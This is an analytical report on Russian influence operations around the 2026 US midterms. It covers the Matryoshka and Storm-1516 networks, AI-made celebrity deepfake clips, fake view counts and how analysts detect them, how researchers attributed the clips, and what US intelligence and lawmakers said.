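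It is less clear whether any celebrity clip reached 200,000 views, because that figure is a maximum and the summaries do not connect it to a particular video. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an AI-written comparison of news coverage, credits Antibot4Navalny with finding the pattern and attributes it specifically to Matryoshka posts. If that is right, the figure comes from the network that posted the celebrity clips, not from Russian bots in general. But the post that reached it may have been one of the many that attacked a candidate without using a celebrity.

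### How view inflation works

View inflation means artificially raising a post's view count so that it overstates how many people saw the post. An operator publishes a clip from a fake profile and has a large group of bots load the post. If the platform doesn't recognise these visits as automated, it adds them to the total. People who later see the post can't tell how many of the views came from bots.

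Fake engagement is easy to buy. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre that regularly tests how well platforms resist manipulation, bought some on seven platforms. For little money, it received over 100,000 units of engagement from more than 30,000 fake accounts. Matryoshka's operators may have bought their views from a similar seller or used their own bots.

Fake views are harder to investigate than fake reposts. X lets anyone see which accounts reposted a post, so an analyst can check those profiles for signs of automation, but it doesn't show who viewed the post. This may be why the network's posts had so many views and so few reposts, although fake views may also have been cheaper.

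The inflated view counts can mislead even journalists and politicians. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German outlet Correctiv, found that the network's posts about the German elections reached hardly anyone. X's view counts, some media reports and some politicians had given the impression that the posts reached tens of thousands of people.

### How analysts detect inflated views

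Outside analysts cannot see who viewed a post, so they look for patterns that a real audience rarely produces.

One sign that views may be automated is a count that rises quickly and then stops. If people were behind a post's 200,000 views in an hour, some would share it and others would find it later in their feeds, so the count would keep rising more slowly for hours or days.

Analysts also compare the views with the size of the account and the response to the post. BBC's *FBI issues warning over two fake election videos*, about the 2024 election, describes clips with tens of thousands of views on accounts that had few followers. The clips drew very few comments, which the BBC considered a telltale sign of bots. A post from an unknown account can occasionally become popular with real viewers, but it usually draws comments when it does.

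The likes sometimes look more suspicious than the views. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) examined fake videos about election fraud in the same format as this network's. None had passed 7,000 views, but one post had 291 likes, or at least one for every 24 views, and no replies or reposts. Other posts had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all apparently from a bot network whose accounts also routinely reposted cryptocurrency content.

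A low rate of interaction proves little by itself, because many people scroll past posts without reacting. The sudden stop is stronger evidence, particularly if it happens to many posts from the same network. X could settle the question from its own records, but outsiders have less data than they used to. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) describes the same obstacle in examining a different claim, that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots.

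### How small is the real audience?

A post with 200,000 displayed views and 40 interactions would have one interaction for every 5,000 views. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different posts. The 200,000 is the maximum Bloomberg reported, and the 40 stands in for MS NOW's "dozens". If "dozens" means anything from 24 to 96, the rate is between about one in 8,000 and one in 2,000.

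The same 40 interactions can give a rough idea of the real audience. They would imply 4,000 views by real people if one real viewer in 100 reacted, or 40,000 if one in 1,000 did. Both rates are assumptions, and the estimates would be too high if some of the interactions also came from bots.

According to The Stochastic Parrot, the magazine Mother Jones estimated that a few thousand real X users saw one post. This second-hand estimate is close to the lower result. A few thousand people is a reasonable guess for one of the more popular celebrity posts. Even if each of the first eight posts had 4,000 real views, the total would be 32,000, and some of those views would come from the same people.

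### Reach through news coverage

More people probably learned about the celebrity clips from journalists than from the network's own posts. MS NOW, The New York Times and Bloomberg all covered them, and each has a far larger audience than the posts seem to have had. Their readers were told the videos were fake, so they should be counted separately from people who came across a clip on X without a warning. The Insider chose not to link to the original posts to avoid helping them spread.

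Researchers found a similar pattern in Germany shortly before the American clips appeared. ISD concluded that the network's posts seemed to have limited reach unless the media or others amplified them, and that engagement with the posts showed signs of manipulation. According to Bernhard, the operators even email newsrooms and fact-checkers to point out their own fakes and ask for a check.

Bernhard also noticed that many of the fake German news reports were in English, and some of the posts carrying them were in languages such as Spanish or Japanese. German voters were probably not the main audience for those posts. The September 18 post of the celebrity clips, however, was in English and addressed American voters. The clips may have been a more serious attempt to reach the public directly, even if it mostly failed.

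### How the Talarico videos spread

Two videos falsely accusing Talarico of sexual assault appeared on an X account that used the name of a real former student. The man told Lead Stories in an interview that he was not the person in the video and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

NPR did not name Talarico when it reported how the videos spread, but the date, the pair of videos and the Russian operation all match. The account that posted them was only a month old and had few followers. Its profile listed a location in the United States, but X warned that the account might be using a proxy, which can hide a user's location. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately.

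About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. Researchers told NPR that these accounts had spread stories from Storm-1516 before. Other accounts then reshared the three accounts' posts in replies to politicians and journalists, who could publicize the accusation further.

The threat intelligence company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for one of the videos within 24 hours. Meduza, citing NBC News, later reported more than 1.3 million for one post. The numbers differ partly because views had more time to accumulate before the later count, and perhaps also because one is for a video and the other for a post. They may include many of the same views, so they can't be added together to get a total.

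Some of these views may be fake as well. Fifteen accounts took part in the first push, and neither NPR nor Meduza described an hour-by-hour check like the one that exposed inflated counts on the other network's posts. Shares are a better sign of a real audience. MPR News reported that copies of the Talarico video and a similar one about Sherrod Brown were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. The most popular early celebrity posts had only dozens of interactions of all kinds.

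### Why real influencers made the difference

A bot can repost a video, but it often has no followers, or only other bots. When a popular account posts the video, its thousands of followers may see it in their feeds, and some pass it on. The video then no longer depends on the obscure account that first posted it, and copies can stay up after X removes the original.

Followers are also more likely to believe someone they know and often agree with. Linvill told NPR that Russian operations use influencers who "know their audience" and "are part of that audience", much as a company might pay a popular figure to recommend its shoes. Michigan Public (2024) reported his observation that Storm-1516 was turning to real people instead of bots or fake accounts to spread its videos. In the Talarico case, the operation seems to have used bots for the first push and influencers for the much larger second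 one.

One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. Someone may have paid for this post, but the advertising doesn't prove it. The owner may instead have shared the accusation because they believed it or because scandal attracts attention.

The order of events suggests that influencers were important to the spread, but does not prove this. A stronger test would compare view counts just before and a few hours after the three large accounts joined in, but the available reports give no figure for the first 12 hours. The subject may also have helped, since a personal accusation against a named candidate in a close race is more newsworthy than an actor's complaint about Democrats in general.

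The celebrity clips did not spread far, despite their shocking claims and famous faces. They seem to have lacked a popular account with real followers.

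## Which network posted the videos, and how did researchers recognise it?

Researchers attribute the celebrity clips to Matryoshka, a network of fake accounts that has posted forged news reports since 2023. Antibot4Navalny matched the accounts that posted the first clips to the network, and the analysis company Graphika recognised the network's video style and the way it spreads posts. There is strong evidence that Matryoshka posted the clips, but much weaker evidence about who runs it.

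### Where the names come from

Antibot4Navalny named the network after the Russian nesting doll because its bots hide behind one another and pass disinformation through several layers, according to The Insider. Recorded Future dates the name to January 2024, when Antibot4Navalny and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published their findings on an anti-Ukrainian disinformation campaign.

CheckFirst and Reset Tech named the network "Operation Overload" for its effect on journalists. In the subtitle of their first report on it, they describe pro-Russian actors flooding newsrooms with fake content to divert journalists' efforts. The third name, Storm-1679, comes from Microsoft, which gives provisional numbers to groups it is still investigating.

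### How the layers of accounts work

In the network's basic method, one account posts a fake and other accounts then share that post in replies to journalists, news organisations and fact-checkers. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described this method in 2024 and called the accounts that post the fakes "seeders" and those that share them "quoters". Someone who sees the fake in a reply can click through from the quoter's post to the seeder's, but neither profile leads to the person who made the video.

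The accounts are disposable. ISD found one with a single post and two followers. Graphika described some of the accounts that posted about the midterms as "repurposed", so they had probably been used for something else before. In early 2025, accounts in the network took the names of real people who had not yet joined Bluesky, including political candidates and university staff.

Matryoshka's operators email newsrooms asking them to check the network's own fakes, and also tag news organisations and fact-checkers on X. A typical post about the German elections had one sentence of text, a forged news video and a long row of tags, which in one post named 16 media organisations.

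A fact-checker who answers such a request loses time, and the resulting article may reach far more people than the post did. But the network also keeps sending samples of its work to the people best able to recognise it.

In its study of early 2025, ISD found a single post from the network that gained substantial organic engagement on X. It falsely claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. The post drew more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it, so it also owed its reach to an account with a real following.

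### Germany, Sweden and France in 2026

The network was busy in Europe over the summer, before the American clips appeared. In Germany, the 269 posts ISD collected between June 24 and September 1 attacked the federal government and candidates in state and local elections. The operators seem to have tried one accusation after another. Within three weeks, one account made four substantially different allegations against the same candidate from the left-wing party Die Linke.

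The network was also careless. Of the 31 news outlets it impersonated, 20 were German, yet only seven of the 269 posts were in German. Some posts misspelled a candidate's name or assigned the candidate to the wrong party, and in one post the caption and the video were about different politicians.

The network published six videos in Sweden on August 18, ahead of the September parliamentary election. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* lists the outlets they impersonated: the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, the Polish broadcaster TVP World, AFP, Der Spiegel, Euronews and DW. Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster reported on the videos the next day. Another forged Euronews video, which appeared on August 20, claimed that Russian election interference was a myth spread by ruling parties and candidates in Sweden, Germany and France.

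The main French target was Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister and a candidate for president in 2027. Lautman described fake reports about him that looked like the work of major French media. By the end of August the network had added Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, to its stories about Attal. In September the network, which also reuses footage, used Kristersson again, accusing him of running a corruption scheme with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

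### Antibot4Navalny's evidence: the accounts

Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider links to the original posts of the first sixteen celebrity clips. The Insider says the links confirm that the accounts belong to Matryoshka. It presented this as fact and gave no level of confidence. Antibot4Navalny worked quickly, since The Insider published its Russian article on September 12, the second of the two days the clips appeared.

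This is potentially the best kind of evidence. If an account posted one of the network's German fakes in August and a celebrity clip in September, the same people very probably controlled it both times. Someone else could imitate the style of the videos, but they would have to break into the account to post from it.

The Insider did not explain how the group matched the accounts. Some of the network's accounts have only one post and therefore no history. For these, analysts have to rely on less reliable signs, such as which accounts share the post.

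Outsiders cannot repeat the check either, because The Insider withheld the links and X has suspended the accounts that Graphika found sharing videos about Democrats over the same days. Withholding the links is defensible, but it means readers have to trust an anonymous group and the newsroom that saw its evidence.

### Graphika's evidence: the videos and how they spread

Graphika gave a more formal judgment on September 21 in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, which covers posts from September 7 to 14, including videos in which Sarah Jessica Parker and Julia Roberts seem to promote #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The company assessed "with high confidence" that Operation Overload and the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI) had produced the material. The late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded R-FBI.

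When analysts express high confidence in a conclusion, they mean that the evidence is good, though the conclusion could still be wrong. Graphika said it based its conclusion on the characteristics of the posts and videos and the tactics used to spread them. It did not say that it had traced payments, devices or people.

Graphika attributed the German and American material as a whole to Overload and the foundation, which also leaves some doubt about which group did what. The only item it traced directly to the foundation is an article on the foundation's own website, which accused Merz of trying to sabotage opposing parties before the Berlin election. The celebrity clips resemble Overload's earlier work much more than that article, so Overload probably made them.

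Graphika's account differs from others in two details. Graphika wrote that the makers had added text to authentic footage of the celebrities, but it did not mention altered sound. Some clips may have had both added text and altered sound, as the Harris clip did. Graphika also dated the videos attacking Democrats to September 10–14, which starts a day earlier than the posts The Insider counted. That range covers every kind of video about Democrats, so a celebrity clip may or may not have been online on September 10.

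Graphika also documented forged news clips that the network posted after its exposure. In a forged BBC clip, the MS NOW reporter Brandy Zadrozny seems to say that Democrats are running a "false flag" disinformation campaign. In a forged Politico clip, she seems to say that hysteria about Russia is hurting the party's approval rating. These two clips support Shalev's account of a fake retraction. A forged CNN clip claims that Parker, Roberts and Christopher Lloyd are among the actors suing over the use of their likenesses.

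These replies to the press make the attribution more convincing because their message is nearly the same as that of the forged Euronews video from Sweden three weeks earlier, which claimed that politicians had invented the Russian threat for their own purposes. Outsiders can check some of this because Graphika published screenshots and linked to several of the posts.

### The German campaign of September 1

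The closest match to the celebrity clips is #StopMerzToday, a campaign Matryoshka launched in Germany on September 1. ISD described it on September 4, a week before the first American clips appeared, so those clips could not have influenced its description.

The makers took real recordings of Sarah Jessica Parker and the boxer Mike Tyson from their Cameo profiles. After a few moments, each video switched to stock footage or still images while an AI-generated imitation of the celebrity's voice continued. The message was that Merz was a warmonger and that voters should not support his party, the CDU. In one video, the fake Parker offered her used underwear to anyone who donated €100,000 to the campaign.

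Ten days later, a video appeared to show Parker telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Like the earlier campaign, the American one used a hashtag, a celebrity's image and an appeal to reject one party, and at least three of its clips also combined Cameo recordings with other footage. The network already had Cameo footage of Parker, so her CNN clip may well come from Cameo too.

Matryoshka had reused celebrity footage before. ISD found a doctored Cameo video of the actor James Marsters that first carried the hashtag #NoWeaponsforZelensky and later reappeared with #TimeToDivideGermany.

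A shared format is still weaker evidence than a shared account. The Record reported that a Russia-aligned group was already doctoring celebrity greetings in 2023, and Microsoft did not identify that group as Matryoshka. Analysts have nevertheless relied on resemblance in other cases. In its *Investigation* (2024), DFRLab connected fake videos about election fraud to Operation Overload partly because they strongly resembled the network's earlier posts. One of those videos contained a possibly AI-generated recording of the FBI director, Christopher Wray. The German and American celebrity campaigns share many unusual details, which makes coincidence less likely.

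### Do the timing and the view counts fit?

According to Torres's summary of the New York Times report, Jean Le Roux, a senior researcher at Graphika, said the American material emerged just after the elections in Germany and Sweden, which suggested that the operators had moved on to a new country.

The dates only partly support this. Berlin voted on September 20, nine days after the first celebrity clips, but the campaigns overlapped: according to Graphika's own report, the network was posting about Germany and the United States in the same week. Even if the dates matched perfectly, they would be weak evidence, because anyone who wanted to influence the midterms would have had reason to start in September.

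The timing of the posts fits the network's earlier pattern less well. ISD found that all the posts in its German collection appeared from Monday to Friday, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. German time. But some of the first celebrity clips appeared on September 12, a Saturday. A clip posted just after midnight in Moscow would have gone up late on Friday evening in Germany, which is still outside those hours. The operators may have worked later to reach an American audience. The mismatch is too small to outweigh the other evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on posting hours to identify the network.

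The view counts fit Matryoshka better. ISD recorded a German post that had nine views right after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. According to Torres, the Jamie Lee Curtis video had nearly 200,000 views on X within a day, close to the maximum that Bloomberg reported for Russian bots' posts. Fake views alone would not identify Matryoshka, because anyone can buy them.

The network's habit of tagging newsrooms may be missing altogether. The Insider's description of the American posts does not mention any tags.

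### What Darren Linvill's evidence covers

In October, Linvill linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 in comments to NPR, but he did not present separate evidence about the celebrity clips.

His reasoning in the Talarico case is still a useful comparison because it also relied on the format (face-swapped actors) and on accounts that had spread the operation's stories before. His remark about the playbook used across Europe supports the general picture of the celebrity clips, but it does not identify who posted them.

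### Could a teenager have made them?

In a FrontPage Magazine column, Daniel Greenfield objected to the attribution. He argued that because AI voice cloning and fake video are widely available, the clips could be Russian but could equally be the product of "some teenager's overpowered gaming PC".

Greenfield was right about the tools. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, an article by Gilbert first published by WIRED, reports that Matryoshka itself uses consumer AI products. The clips didn't require rare equipment, which would have pointed to a government or a large company, so the technique doesn't show who made them.

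The researchers argued that these posts came from accounts, and followed habits, that they had already seen, not that only Russia could have made the videos. Investigators can find out who made a particular video even when almost anyone could have made it. With "just as easily", Greenfield treats the ability to make a video as if it were evidence of having made it.

A teenager working alone would also have had to do much more than clone voices. They would have needed accounts that looked like Matryoshka's to people who follow the network every day, and a format that the network had used in Germany the week before. When journalists exposed the clips, the teenager would have had to respond with forged BBC, Politico and CNN reports. None of this requires a government, and some of it takes few resources, but a prankster is unlikely to have done all of it.

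A deliberate imitator is a more serious possibility than a prankster. ISD had in effect published instructions on September 4, and someone could have followed them to embarrass Russia, or to hurt Democrats and have Russia take the blame. Imitation would explain the shared format but not the use of Matryoshka's own accounts. The answer to Greenfield therefore depends heavily on Antibot4Navalny's evidence about the accounts. The public cannot check that evidence, and Greenfield would have had a better argument if he had asked to see it.

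There are still good reasons to trust the group. AFP published an investigation with it in 2024, and The Insider saw the links to the celebrity posts. Graphika, a company with a professional reputation to protect, reached the same conclusion about the network. Its researchers could have started from posts that Antibot4Navalny had already flagged, so their conclusion may not be fully independent, but they gave their own grounds for it. Matryoshka is by far the most likely source of the clips.

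### Who runs Matryoshka?

Nobody has publicly identified the people who run the network. DW wrote in its fact-check on the German elections that nobody had established a definitive link to the Russian state, though there was evidence that Russian speakers were behind the network. ISD calls it a Russian operation "aligned with the Kremlin", which describes whose interests the network serves but not who pays for it.

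One example of the language evidence is a Spanish post among the German fakes, which accused a candidate of the Free Democratic Party (FDP in German) but called the party "SvDP". That abbreviation makes no sense in Spanish or German, but it matches the first letters of the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*. Someone probably wrote the text in Russian and had software translate it. However, many people outside Russia speak Russian, so the mistake cannot show who employs the writer.

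The network's choice of targets also suits the Russian government. In Germany it attacked established parties and spared the far-right AfD and the left-wing BSW, both of which have called for an end to the EU's sanctions against Russia. But a private group that shared the Russian government's views could have chosen the same targets.

Technical evidence may offer a stronger lead. Recorded Future (2024) found that Operation Overload shares infrastructure with Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, which relies on fake websites. It also judged that a third, similar operation was almost certainly the work of the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow, partly on the basis of leaked company documents. The company is therefore a plausible suspect for Matryoshka too. But different customers can use the same servers and accounts, and tactics are easy to copy.

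Graphika's inclusion of the R-FBI suggests a different connection, to what remains of Prigozhin's organisations. Both leads could be right, because several contractors may work on related projects. American intelligence agencies have separate, classified assessments and may know more than outside researchers.

### How Matryoshka differs from Storm-1516

Matryoshka and Storm-1516 use quite different methods, but news reports often mention them together. Both are Russian operations that use AI, both attacked Talarico and other Democrats in the autumn of 2026, and Matryoshka's third name, Storm-1679, looks almost the same as Storm-1516. NPR's story of October 23, for example, opens with celebrity videos and forged news reports and then turns to an accusation that came from Storm-1516.

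| | Matryoshka | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fake | Short video with a real news outlet's logo, sometimes with a celebrity's footage and a cloned voice | Staged testimony or scene with an actor, often with a face swapped by AI |
| Where it starts | Disposable accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok | A new account, or a website that poses as a news outlet |
| How it spreads | Bots, fake views and messages to newsrooms | Bots at first, then influencers with large followings |
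| French targets in 2026 | Gabriel Attal | Édouard Philippe and Raphaël Glucksmann |
| Example from the midterms | The celebrity clips | The sexual assault accusation against Talarico |

Storm-1516 puts more effort into each story. During the 2024 presidential campaign, it published a staged video about a hit-and-run in which Kamala Harris supposedly injured someone in 2011. According to Michigan Public, the video appeared on the website of a nonexistent San Francisco television station. Another of its fakes that year seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump.

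Such stories can spread widely. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study in which Linvill, his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren and others followed Storm-1516's false stories about President Zelensky from social media into Google searches. Matryoshka's German posts, by contrast, seem to have reached few people directly.

Linvill called Storm-1516 "IRA 2.0" in 2024, after the Internet Research Agency, the Prigozhin company whose employees posed as ordinary Americans online during the 2016 election. He believed the same people were involved. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and the New York Times traced a network of websites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Some of those sites carried Storm-1516's stories. Dougan denies working for the Russian government, but documents obtained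 by a European intelligence agency show him working directly with the Russian military. Meduza also reported that Storm-1516 has links to Russian military intelligence.

None of this evidence applies to Matryoshka. A report that treats the two operations as one may wrongly attribute the Talarico video's much larger audience to the celebrity clips, or present Matryoshka as a proven project of Russian military intelligence.

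The two operations may still be connected. In 2024 Linvill and Warren linked Storm-1516 to the R-FBI, as PolitiFact reported, and in September 2026 Graphika named the same foundation alongside Operation Overload. If both findings are right, one organisation has ties to both operations, although their accounts and videos are distinct.

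## What did US intelligence say, and did it refer to these videos?

US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was running an online campaign around the 2026 midterms, but they do not seem to have publicly mentioned the celebrity videos. Anonymous officials and two Democratic members of Congress made the agencies' findings public. Neither lawmaker mentions the fake celebrities in the remarks that Reuters, The Record and NPR published. Some news reports credit US intelligence with exposing the videos, probably because they confuse its findings with those of private researchers.

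### The September assessments

The New York Times published the first account on September 18. According to NV's summary, classified assessments from "recent months" had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised another campaign to spread content on social media and amplify divisions among Americans. Officials told the Times that the campaign seemed less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. Torres adds that this was because Moscow was preoccupied with the war in Ukraine and considered midterms less important than presidential elections.

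The claim that the Kremlin authorised a campaign is stronger than any that researchers have made about Matryoshka, whose operators nobody has publicly identified. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may have evidence of official approval that researchers lack. The summaries do not describe the agencies' evidence or give their level of confidence.

The assessments concerned a campaign, not particular videos. The first celebrity clips appeared a week before the Times article, so assessments written over several months are very unlikely to have relied on them. An official could still have told the newspaper that the clips were part of the authorised campaign, but NV does not report this. It credits researchers in the United States and Europe with detecting the network's new activity.

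### The October report

On October 15, the Bloomberg article *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said that Russia had been the most aggressive of the three countries online. One of them said that Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine.

Six days later, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, spoke to reporters about a newer classified report. According to the Reuters article *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026), they had requested an election security briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They said they could not describe the false stories Russia was spreading because the material was classified.

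Himes and Warner could describe Russia's conduct in general terms. Himes called it "the same old, same old" and said the Russians were "throwing everything out there" to create a sense of chaos. Warner said that Russia had spread disinformation to undermine Democrats in every election cycle since 2016.

The report also covered Russia's use of AI. Meduza, summarising Politico, wrote that Moscow was using AI tools to spread false stories and make voters distrust particular candidates and the vote itself. *Кремль взялся за американские выборы* (Kmetik, 2026), the Ukrainian magazine Focus's summary of the same article, reports Warner as saying that the tools let Russia spread manipulative content faster and influence American voters more precisely.

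The phrase "AI tools" covers much more than cloned celebrity voices. A week earlier, Warner talked to Bloomberg about foreign actors using AI to plan operations and choose their audiences. Drozdiak's examples include a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank aimed at Latin America. A classified report on Russia's use of AI could discuss such planning at length without mentioning deepfakes.

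### Who linked the celebrity videos to US intelligence?

News organisations differed on who had identified the videos, even when they were summarising the same article. The first three accounts in the table all draw on the Times report of September 18.

| Account | What it describes | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| NV, September 19 | Videos about Senate candidates, some made to look like news reports | Researchers, including Graphika |
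| 24 Канал, September 19 | Videos in which Hollywood stars seem to discuss the contest for the Senate | US intelligence |
| Torres, September 23 | Videos impersonating Hollywood celebrities, as part of the campaign the Kremlin approved | US intelligence for the campaign, Graphika for the network |
| Meduza's headline, October 23 | Deepfake celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats | US intelligence |
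| Meduza's text, October 23 | The same videos | Antibot4Navalny |
| NPR, October 23 | AI-manipulated videos of celebrities, released by Russian operatives | Nobody in particular |

24 Канал makes the most direct claim, that American intelligence services had found Russian bots making the celebrity fakes, but it is probably mistaken. If the agencies had identified the videos, the Times would have had a much bigger story, and NV and Torres would hardly have turned to a private company for the attribution. The Times described a classified finding about Russia and then gave researchers' examples of Russian activity, and someone summarizing the article may have attributed both to the agencies.

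Meduza's headline has a similar problem. It describes the deepfake celebrities and then adds, "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it." But the article cites the classified report only for the general claim that Russia was running an online campaign against candidates. It discusses the celebrity videos two paragraphs later and credits Antibot4Navalny with both the warning and the link to Matryoshka. The article doesn't quote an intelligence official on the videos, and neither Warner nor Himes mentions them in it.

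NPR's story comes closest to connecting a lawmaker with the clips. It opens with the reporter's list of Russian fakes, which includes the celebrity videos, and soon quotes Himes saying, "It's a carnival out there." Himes was describing Russia's efforts as a whole, though a listener might think he was talking about the celebrities.

According to Landay, Warner noted news reports that James Talarico and Jon Ossoff "in particular are being dinged" by fake advertisements made with AI. He was citing the press, not the classified report. He may have meant the celebrity clips, some of which reportedly named both men. He could also have meant the false sexual assault videos about Talarico, which had appeared the day before, or something else.

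The lawmakers' silence about the celebrity videos is only weak evidence that the report left them out, since the lawmakers could not have revealed a classified passage. They could have mentioned press coverage of the videos, as Warner did with the advertisements, but the meeting with reporters was short, so they may have left it out.

The agencies may not have been following the clips. On October 16 the Times reported that the analysis company Alethea had found a new series of posts about Israel from Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that shares infrastructure with Matryoshka. InternetUA's *РФ активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, says that American officials familiar with the intelligence did not know of this campaign, but did know that Doppelgänger and the Moscow company behind it had become more active. The agencies may likewise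 have known that Matryoshka was active without having seen the celebrity videos.

### Democrats, or supporters of Ukraine?

The accounts of the October report also differ on whom Russia was targeting. Landay's headline names Democrats. NPR reported that the document showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) names both groups.

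Warner's wording may explain some of the difference. He introduced his statement that Russia was "going after Democrats" with "I would argue", which sounds more like his reading of the evidence than a quotation from the document. According to Matishak's 2026 article in The Record, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, both men hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been, but suggested that Russia was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue.

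The broader description is probably closer to the classified text. Two Democrats had little political reason to add Republicans to the list of Russia's targets, and Drozdiak's source had already described the targets as lawmakers who supported Ukraine, without naming a party. The two descriptions overlap heavily because many Democrats supported aid to Ukraine.

The officials who spoke to the Times in September had given yet another description of the targets, saying that Russia wanted chaos more than a win for either party. But Torres pointed out that every documented example attacked Democrats. The celebrity clips fit Warner's version best, because they call the whole Democratic Party criminal and only some of them mention Ukraine.

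### No attack on voting systems

According to both the September and October accounts, nobody had found a Russian attack on voting systems. Himes went further, saying nothing suggested that Russia or other countries, including China, had "either the capability or the intent" to interfere with the voting itself. He said, however, that China was again trying to influence voters in a more targeted way.

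The finding has limits because intelligence agencies can miss an attack, and Himes was speaking almost two weeks before Election Day. Agencies can also detect a country's attempt to break into voting equipment more easily than they can be sure it has no wish to. Still, two Democrats who expected their party to do well had no obvious reason to exaggerate or play down the threat of hacking, and the anonymous officials had told reporters much the same.

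Himes and Warner also had reason to emphasise it because they expected President Trump to reject a Democratic victory, possibly by claiming that a foreign country had hacked the vote. According to Matishak, they had asked Clayton and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, to be available on Election Day in case Trump made such a claim. Himes could then at least go on television and say that no briefing had supported it. According to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026), White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis replied that Trump had "done more than any other President" for free and fair elections.

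A false claim of hacking could have helped Russia too. Himes said that part of the Russian message was "don't trust your voting machines."

### Republicans, Clayton and the White House

Both lawmakers who described the report were Democrats, whose party was the main target of the fakes. They had a political interest in telling voters about Russian attacks on Democrats, particularly when, as Landay noted, Trump had eased sanctions on Russia and increased pressure on Ukraine. But other members of the intelligence committees could presumably read the report too, so inventing a finding would have been risky.

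A spokesperson for Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, accused Warner and Himes of a selective approach to the facts and pointed to other threats, according to Kmetik. Kmetik does not report the spokesperson saying that the report lacked such a finding about Russia, which would have been a much more damaging response. Crawford had also arranged another election security briefing for his committee the following week, according to Matishak.

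In July, *Ross Leads Lawmakers in Calling for Federal Review of Russian Election Interference*, from the office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, announced a bipartisan letter asking the administration to assess the threat to the midterms. The signatories cited Russia's recent campaigns in Moldova and Armenia, where they said its methods included deepfakes. The letter came two months before the celebrity clips, so it shows only that members of both parties expected something like them.

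Clayton does not appear to have spoken publicly about the October report. Neither his office nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

In mid-July, when Clayton was still a nominee, *National Intelligence nominee Jay Clayton faces questions over potential election interference* (Burnett, 2026) reported that Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee feared he would use the job to undermine election security. By October, Warner and Himes said they had better access to intelligence under him, according to DiMolfetta.

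The White House did answer Bloomberg. Bis said the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes, making election infrastructure more secure and protecting voters from fraud and coercion. In the quoted statement, Bis does not mention Russia or fake videos.

### Russia's denials

The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to Bloomberg and did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, commented on American elections before and after the videos appeared, but only in general terms. In July he said Russia had never interfered in other countries' internal affairs, according to Sputnik's *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026). On November 2, the day before the vote, he called the midterms an internal US matter, according to Lenta.ru's *В Кремле высказались о выборах в США* (2026).

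Neither remark was about the celebrity clips, and the first came two months before them. A general denial is also weak evidence, because a government that ran a covert campaign would deny it too. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the R-FBI, publicly contradicted the Kremlin's position the day before the 2022 midterms, when he said he had interfered in American elections and would continue to.

### Public warnings in 2024 and 2026

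Two years earlier, US agencies had attributed individual fake videos to Russia within days. In October 2024 a video seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly said that Russian actors had made and spread it. A week later they said the same about a video of a man who claimed to be a Haitian immigrant voting repeatedly in Georgia.

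News reports on the celebrity videos cite no similar statement from 2026. A joint statement would have let the public compare the researchers' work with an official attribution, even if the agencies had kept their evidence secret.

By then, the government was less able to issue such warnings. According to Drozdiak, the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), Warner and Himes objected that bipartisan legislation had created the center.

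Earlier signs had suggested that US intelligence agencies were retreating from disclosing foreign election interference. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025) published a letter in which senators worried that Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, might have told agencies to stop disclosing it. Think Politics' *Intelligence report drops election threats for first time in a decade* (2026) reports that the agencies' public threat assessment for 2026 omitted foreign election threats, which every edition since the 2016 interference had covered.

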